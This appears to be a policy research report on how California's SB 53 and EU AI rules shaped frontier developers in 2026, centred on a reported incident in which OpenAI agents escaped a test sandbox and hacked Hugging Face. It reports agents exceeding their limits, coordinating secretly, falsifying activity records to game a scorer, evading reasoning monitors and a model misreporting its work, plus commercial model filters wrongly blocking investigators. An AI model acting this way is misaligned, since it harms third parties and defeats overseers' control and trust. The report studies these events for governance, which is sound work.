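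Meta's new documents are more substantial, though it is harder to tell what prompted them. In April 2026 it published a revised framework and a long safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents both as a response to more capable AI. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes tests for chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the evidence behind the decision to launch. SB 53 required Meta to publish at least a summary of such assessments. A short one would probably have satisfied the law, so the longer report may reflect Meta's own choice more than the legal requirement.

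There is little sign that the law led companies without a framework to write one. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve developers that had published one by late 2025, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral AI and Zhipu (by then using the name Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had one.

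Some of these companies may fall below SB 53's thresholds. Mistral has signed the EU's Code, but a company can comply with the Code without publishing a framework.

### Complaints that companies broke their promises

Before SB 53, companies could ignore their own policies with few consequences. According to company documents cited in Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, in August 2025 xAI published a safety policy and then violated it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety practices, had pointed out the violation. No law at the time required xAI to follow its policy.

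The first known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

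OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him.

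The two sides also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

If OpenAI's reading is right, it followed its framework, though the framework was badly written. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would help the company if the state accused it of misleading the public. But a promise does little to restrain a company that can wait until the promise becomes inconvenient to decide what it meant, so the Midas Project has a strong point when it says that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

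The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project later alleged that OpenAI had released three models without the risk tiers it had promised. That allegation has not led to any announced penalty either.

Zhu's data suggest another possible breach. xAI (2026) put a revised framework into effect on 30 June. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no published account of the revision. SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification if these changes amount to a "material modification", a term the law does not define. A revision of this size seems likely to qualify, though Zhu may have missed a published explanation.

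The California Department of Justice was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law while it investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In the lawsuit that followed in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that the full extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", the Associated Press reports. OpenAI says it has been transparent. Bonta has an interest in making the company look secretive, but if he is right, the state still lacked the information it most wanted after ten months under a transparency law.

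### When companies do not publish

In the EU, the clearest evidence of missing disclosures concerns copyright. In August 2026, a year after the duty to publish a summary of training content began to apply, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies. It told them to supply the missing summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law, according to Mondaq.

The figure does not measure how many companies broke the law, because no one has counted all the companies that owe a summary, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027. It does show that a duty to publish does not make every developer publish promptly. The EU at least has an office that can notice a missing document and demand it.

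New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows how little companies may publish when they can decide whether a law applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias and post a summary of the results online. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and the required notices to job applicants from 13.

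Most of the other employers may still have obeyed the law. It covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and an employer can decide that its tool does not qualify. Outsiders cannot see how the tool is used, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits that employers posted showed results better than a common threshold for suspecting discrimination, possibly because employers with worse results chose not to publish them.

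SB 53 is less open to this problem because compute and revenue are more definite tests than the influence of a hiring tool. The problem could still arise for developers near the thresholds, since outsiders often have to estimate both figures. The best-known developers have all published frameworks, and a journalist would quickly notice if one of them stopped. These companies still decide what their frameworks promise and how precisely, whereas New York employers could decide whether to publish at all.

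### Can disclosure show that a model is safe?

Even complete and honest reports might not show whether a model is dangerous. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws increasingly rely on evidence that tests of a model's behaviour cannot provide. A model that has a hidden aim but behaves well whenever it is being tested would leave the same test record as a model with no such aim, so publishing the record could not show which one is dangerous.

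One study compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary schemes by the access an outsider would need to check the claims involved. It gave SB 53 the worst of its three ratings because checking claims about catastrophic abilities would require looking inside models, and independent testers usually lack that access.

The argument has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. Behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased in a specified way. They can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting a serious software flaw, when it does so in a test, but they cannot prove that it lacks one. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they assess and manage risk, not to prove that dangerous abilities are absent, so the objection applies more to readers who treat a transparency report as a certificate of safety than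 to the law.

Disclosure can also be useful without proving that a model is safe. The Midas Project could make its February complaint only because it had both OpenAI's framework and the safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex to compare. Stelling and colleagues add that public scores can push companies to improve, since reputation affects whom they can hire and how regulators treat them. Evidence for this from the transparency index is mixed. Companies published a good deal of new information when researchers asked for it in 2024, but the lower scores in 2025 suggest that the pressure did not last.

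Seth and Sankarapu want developers to give outside testers evidence from inside their models. One technique, the linear probe, is a simple statistical tool for finding patterns in a model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But they accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to prove that a model has no hidden aims.

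How much access would help depends on what an auditor wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much access they had to the model's internals, how many queries they could make, and how much computing power they had. For estimating whether a simple model treated two groups differently, queries and computing power mattered more than access. For detecting lies in four large language models, most of the benefit of access came from the first level of access to the models' internal activity. On kinds of lies that the auditors had not been trained on, more computing power helped, but more access did not always help.

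The remaining task is the most relevant to disclosure laws. The auditors had to detect when a developer had replaced a model's real answer with the model's answer to a different question, and access to the model's internals was decisive. Goyal and colleagues tested small models they had built themselves, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. If it does, someone who sees only what a company publishes would find it very hard to detect falsified test results.

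## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of incident reporting

Besides describing their plans in safety frameworks, developers are supposed to file incident reports with officials when something has gone wrong. California's reporting duty had its first major test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

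### What happened and who disclosed it

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with the normal safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test, and broke in, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

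Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test. They decide that it can continue. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the internal software service, and take it offline. Tests resume two days later. |
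| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports. |

OpenAI's July announcement did not mention the warning signs from May to early July. In August the company conceded that some of them could have led it to respond sooner.

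Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests. It reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations after a setup error left the tests connected to the internet, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. Meta also reported a breakout, and in September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered other companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had warned that silence from companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind did not mean they had no such incidents, as the later disclosures confirmed.

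### California's four categories

One of the four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury. The agents took credentials, code and private data from Hugging Face, but nobody has reported that they took a frontier model's weights or that anyone was hurt.

Another kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The agents' behaviour fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the intrusion fell far short of the deaths, injuries or damage that the definition also requires.

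A loss of control also counts if it causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents for days, but again no one was injured.

That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI soon after OpenAI's announcement, thought it "far from clear" that the intrusion qualified. This category has three conditions:

- The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every means available to solve the task, and in July outsiders did not know whether they had hidden anything. The outside investigators later found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. But they did so to fool the test's automated scorer, so OpenAI could argue that they were not trying to escape its monitoring.
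- The deception must not occur in a test designed to provoke it. This condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception.
- The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because almost any improvement in a model raises the risk somewhat and the damage here was so limited. On the other hand, OpenAI itself called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", and hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack that the company missed for days. An official could reasonably have decided that this was enough.

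The state decided that the intrusion was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This was 16 days before the investigators published their evidence of falsified records. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not explain why this incident did not meet the threshold.

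Legislators had narrowed the definition to address opposition to the bill. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes, including one that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Under the earlier wording, the loss of control alone might have qualified. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion too, though he has an interest in defending his bill.

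The state might have learned little even from a qualifying report. The report would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, and OpenAI's public announcement already contained more than the brief notice SB 53 requires. The narrow definition matters most for incidents that nobody publicises.

Members of the public can also file reports through the state's online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore alert the state directly. But the office is required to review only developers' reports, and a victim may not know which developer's model attacked it.

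### What the EU required

The EU's rules fit the intrusion better. OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. OpenAI found evidence of a connection on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July, even though nobody was hurt.

It is less certain that the duty applied, because the AI Act exempts testing before sale. The exemption may well cover the research model, which did most of the hacking. It is less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, although the agents used a version with fewer safeguards than the one customers had.

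EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said OpenAI had reported incidents to the AI Office. But neither the reports nor their dates are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reported this intrusion within five days.

The Commission also had no enforcement powers until 2 August. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained that Europe had responded to the intrusion with "silence", according to Soares. When reporting is confidential, outsiders may see no response even if companies are filing reports.

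### Where the information came from

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run entirely by AI agents. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work, so the company used an open Chinese model instead.

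OpenAI then identified the attacker, which Hugging Face had been unable to do. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Its August report was much fuller and included the missed warnings. But Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

OpenAI also let in investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had shared. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

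METR found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. This corrected part of OpenAI's July account, which said the agents were after the test's solutions. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

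OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the incidents in May, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that when drafting and editing, it was sometimes influenced by a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures, including what the company knew and when.

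Journalists found at least one incident that OpenAI had not made public. Mission Local reports that in early September Reuters linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

### Investigations under older laws

State attorneys general could question OpenAI without first showing that a critical safety incident had occurred. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, although the company describes the main model as an internal prototype. Alabama, a member of the coalition, also issued its own subpoena, which its Attorney General's Office announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam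 Altman* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had additional authority over OpenAI. When he approved its restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. His inquiry led to the subpoena in September and the lawsuit in November.

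The Federal Trade Commission used its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

These powers can uncover more than SB 53's short incident reports because officials can demand internal documents and question people under oath. But investigators usually have to hear about an incident before they can investigate it, and investigations are slow. In November, Bonta was still complaining that OpenAI had given him little beyond public information. General investigative powers are therefore a poor substitute for a duty to report incidents that the public has not heard about.

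### Did the laws encourage disclosure?

OpenAI had a strong reason unrelated to AI law to disclose the intrusion. Hugging Face had already announced it and gone to law enforcement, and on 20 July it told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could then expect others to trace the attack to it soon, and it went public on 21 July.

The laws may still have contributed. SB 53's ban on misleading statements and older consumer laws made a cover-up risky, and OpenAI also had to consider the EU's five-day deadline. But much the same laws applied to the incident in Germany, which the public learned about from Reuters. The comparison is imperfect, because that incident may have been less serious and it is unclear when OpenAI learned of it, but it suggests that the laws alone were not enough to make OpenAI tell the public.

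Anthropic's disclosure is slightly better evidence that the law had an effect. No victim is known to have publicly accused the company, and it announced its three incidents three days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. But Anthropic had looked for these incidents because of what happened at OpenAI, which explains the timing at least as well as the law does.

Official records are unlikely to settle the question. The incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to California are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a developer has told the state. The state's first yearly summary of incidents will cover only critical safety incidents that officials have reviewed, and it will probably not include the Hugging Face intrusion.

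Companies could disclose fewer incidents in the future. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI published two accounts of the intrusion and then faced a lawsuit.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to require reports before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive also called for companies to be forced to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web.

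OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53 is narrower. The monitoring OpenAI asked for would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the one on its own systems, where agents gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure on 19 July. The wording Engadget quoted also does not explicitly require companies to report the serious incidents they would watch for.

A broader duty would give officials more reports to sort through. Britain's AI Security Institute saw unauthorised actions in several of its own hacking tests in July. If every such action were reportable, a company that tests its models heavily could overwhelm a small state office. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice at first, with a full account only after the company has dealt with the incident or if officials ask for one.

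Legislators would also have to define the wider category. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the law still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

Another proposal is to give governments regular information about models that companies have not released. SB 53 already does this in part through confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The act expressly lets the state pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it has no similar provision for these summaries. Arnold and Llerena object that information about national security is of little use if it stays in a state agency. But wider sharing would make leaks more likely, and a leaked report could expose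 trade secrets or show attackers where a company's defences are weak.

They also want an agency to have limited power to update the reporting rules and to investigate serious incidents. Investigators could then ask when a company first noticed a problem and how quickly it warned the victims, without depending on terms the company sets. The state would have to pay for technical staff, and developers would be less certain of their duties if an agency could change them. Legislators removed a different rulemaking power from SB 53 in 2025, so this proposal would probably meet resistance too.

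Little of this has become law. In November, *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do. The laws California passed in September dealt with auditors and verification bodies, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft bill has passed. New York and Illinois will shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours in 2027, but they use California's definition of an incident. If the same intrusion happened in 2027, a developer could probably still argue that it had nothing to report in any of the three states.

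## What developers build, test and release

Anthropic and OpenAI held back powerful models three times in 2026. SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models were in force each time, so if regulation has affected the models themselves, these decisions are the most likely examples. Neither company appears to have cited a legal duty as its reason. Companies have cited laws much more readily when keeping products out of Europe.

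| Decision | Law the company cited | Catastrophic-risk rules in force | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to partners, April 2026 | None | SB 53, EU model duties | The model's hacking ability; fear of blame for attacks |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August 2026 | None | SB 53, EU model duties | Its own framework; the Hugging Face intrusion |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None | SB 53, EU model duties | Faults that customers would notice; a lawsuit in Florida |
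| Meta withholds AI upgrades from Europe, June 2024 | EU data protection law | None | Requests from the Irish regulator |
| Apple withholds Siri AI from EU devices, June 2026 | Digital Markets Act (competition law) | EU model duties | Reluctance to give rival assistants the same access |
| Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US export controls | SB 53, EU model duties | None apparent |

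### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. In tests the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the same ability would help attackers if the model were available to everyone.

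In a footnote, Anthropic added that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its voluntary safety framework. Anthropic's separate framework for complying with SB 53 also covers cyberattacks, and the footnote does not mention it. If that framework had required the restriction, the company would have had strong reason to say so.

SB 53 does not limit what a company may release. In a background paper for an August 2026 hearing, California State Assembly staff described both the Mythos decision and SB 53. They did not connect the two, although California's legislators had an obvious interest in crediting their own law.

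Anthropic had good reasons of its own to be careful, because a criminal who used Mythos to break into a bank could have brought the company lawsuits and stricter regulation. Anthropic also intended the restriction to be temporary. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes the company's plan to develop better safeguards on a less dangerous model and eventually give ordinary users models as capable as Mythos. Anthropic released a safer version in June.

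The law may have had more influence on how Anthropic handled the model internally. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done before. SB 53, then eight weeks old, requires large developers to describe how they review a model before using it extensively inside the company. Anthropic said it ran the check because of the model's unusual abilities. That is probably the main reason, but the new requirement could have made a formal check more likely.

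### The pause on Astra

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 for two reasons. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

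OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases these steps on the company's *Preparedness Framework* and mentions no law. The framework is enough to explain them, since it has required safeguards during the development of a critical model since April 2025, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI adopted that rule five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

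SB 53 gave OpenAI a duty concerning Astra, but it applied mostly to the model's release. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI defines its top tier for cyberattacks in almost the same words as the "critical" level, and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. Releasing Astra without new safeguards could therefore have broken a promise that California can enforce. But the framework covers risks from internal use only "in some cases", so it probably did not require the pause.

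The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, because its signatories agreed to stop developing a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, five days before the announcement. The timing is probably a coincidence, since OpenAI said it reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, based on tests from the previous few days.

Fear of a fine is an even less likely motive. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", and it estimated that monitoring its models adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run them. Two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models must have cost the company far more than the $1 million maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, though another escape could have cost it even more.

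The delay was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. At first only a small group of testers could use its strongest hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI warned other users that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

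According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face intrusion. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

The summer's work clearly added safeguards, but it is less clear that GPT-6 Astra itself was safer than the model before it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade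 monitors that read it. Six days after the release, the company revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that a model that never fails in tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating what it did. Mint reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and did not tell users accurately what it had done.

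Customers would dislike these faults even if they posed no catastrophic risk, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix them. But it was also under commercial pressure to release the model anyway. Its annual developer conference was about to begin, and Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news broke. OpenAI still withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that its internal standards had some force.

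Legal pressure was growing too, though not from laws on catastrophic risk. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A US Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week.

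A new incident had also occurred on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The company's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. The agent did not run on GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident must have made managers more cautious about another model that exceeded its authority.

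### Products withheld from the EU

In June 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, Meta said it could not yet bring planned upgrades of its Llama AI product to Europe. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta blamed data protection law and requests from the Irish regulator, which had hindered its plan to train on people's public Facebook and Instagram posts.

Two years later, in June 2026, Apple said it could not currently offer Siri AI, its redesigned assistant, on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches in the EU. It cited a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to competitors. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), Apple said the Commission had rejected all its proposed solutions.

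The Commission disputed this. A spokesperson told Reuters that the decision was "Apple’s and Apple’s only" and that the company had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, according to remarks reproduced in OSnews' *Once again, Apple blatantly lies about the EU’s DMA*. A company may blame a law as a way of lobbying against it, so its stated reason can't be taken as a full explanation.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers looked for releases that reached the EU or Britain later than the United States, or never, and judged the most likely reason from public sources. They found that 11 percent of releases were delayed or never arrived in the EU, and 7 percent in Britain. That makes 68 cases, apparently counting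 the two markets separately.

The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, though only tentatively, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Britain has a similar law, which helps explain the delays there.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Kroet reports that companies cite the Act, along with data protection and competition law, as reasons for late or missing products, but the release record does not seem to fully support their complaints. The EU's longest wait for the world's top-ranked model was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but developers in Europe could build on that model from the day it was available in the United States.

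Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, when the Act's model duties already applied, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. But the data end two months before the Commission could enforce those duties, and companies might worry more about them once they can be fined. The study also covers only four American companies and does not cover products like Siri AI.

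A US government order had a much clearer effect. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some of the company's employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to switch the models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reports. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

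In these cases, Anthropic named the export controls, Apple named the Digital Markets Act and Meta named data protection law. If a law on catastrophic risk had forced the decisions on Mythos or Astra, the company would probably have named it too. The companies' silence about SB 53 and the AI Act therefore suggests that neither law forced those decisions. This is not certain, because a company gains more credit for restraint that looks voluntary and so has a reason not to mention a law.

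### Outside testing before release

Nobody appears to have measured whether outsiders test more models before release now than they did before the new rules. Their access to models has improved in Britain and the United States, but through voluntary arrangements that neither the Code nor SB 53 requires.

The US government was still working out its review process in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), companies did not know how long a review would take or who would see their models. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the Astra delay.

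The evidence that the Code has influenced what testers look for is stronger. Anthropic gave Mythos to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess, one of which is harmful manipulation. The main risks that Anthropic reviewed under its own scaling policy were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research. Manipulation was not among them, so the Code is the most likely reason for testing for it.

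OpenAI's handling of manipulation supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. In April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation as one of the main risks in its Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2025). The law led OpenAI to cover manipulation again a year later, in the framework it wrote for the EU and California, but has not yet led to much testing. OpenAI says in that framework that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may be more useful than testing beforehand.

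Bengio and colleagues warned in February that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it. A company could therefore double the number of outside evaluations and still learn less than before about how its model behaves in ordinary use.

### Have developers avoided the rules?

A developer could try to escape these laws by training a model just under a compute threshold, by moving its training abroad or by keeping the model to itself. There is no good public evidence that developers have done either of the first two. Staying under a threshold would mean giving up computing power that the leading companies are competing to obtain. Moving training abroad would not avoid the EU's duties, which apply to any model on the EU market wherever its developer trained it.

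Economists detect this kind of avoidance by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of cases just below a legal threshold. That would be difficult here because there are few frontier models and many developers do not publish their training compute. A developer could also fall below the threshold for reasons other than avoidance, such as relying more on the compute a model uses when it answers.

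Developers keep powerful models internal, at least for a time. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public learned the model's test results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that the most capable systems now run inside the companies that make them, where they do much of the research on their successors. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time.

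SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a model reaches a third party, so a developer could avoid publicity by keeping its best model in-house. Pistillo and colleagues at the testing organisation Apollo Research attribute the trend toward using models internally to competition, because a company that automates its research moves faster than its rivals. They are more concerned that disclosure about internal use is voluntary and sporadic, with each company choosing its own measures. Without a common measure, outsiders could hardly tell whether a developer kept a model internal to help with research, save computing power or avoid a report.

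### What a privacy law did to phone apps

Regulation can cause large changes in what software companies build. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, took effect in May 2018. The researchers found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

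In an economic model of the app market, the law reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long term. That estimate does not include the benefits of better privacy, and some of the missing apps may have collected data people would not have wanted to share.

The fall in new apps is the more troubling result for regulators, because people can't complain about missing a product they don't know could have existed. If AI rules discouraged developers in the same way, a list of delayed releases such as GovAI's would omit the products that were never built.

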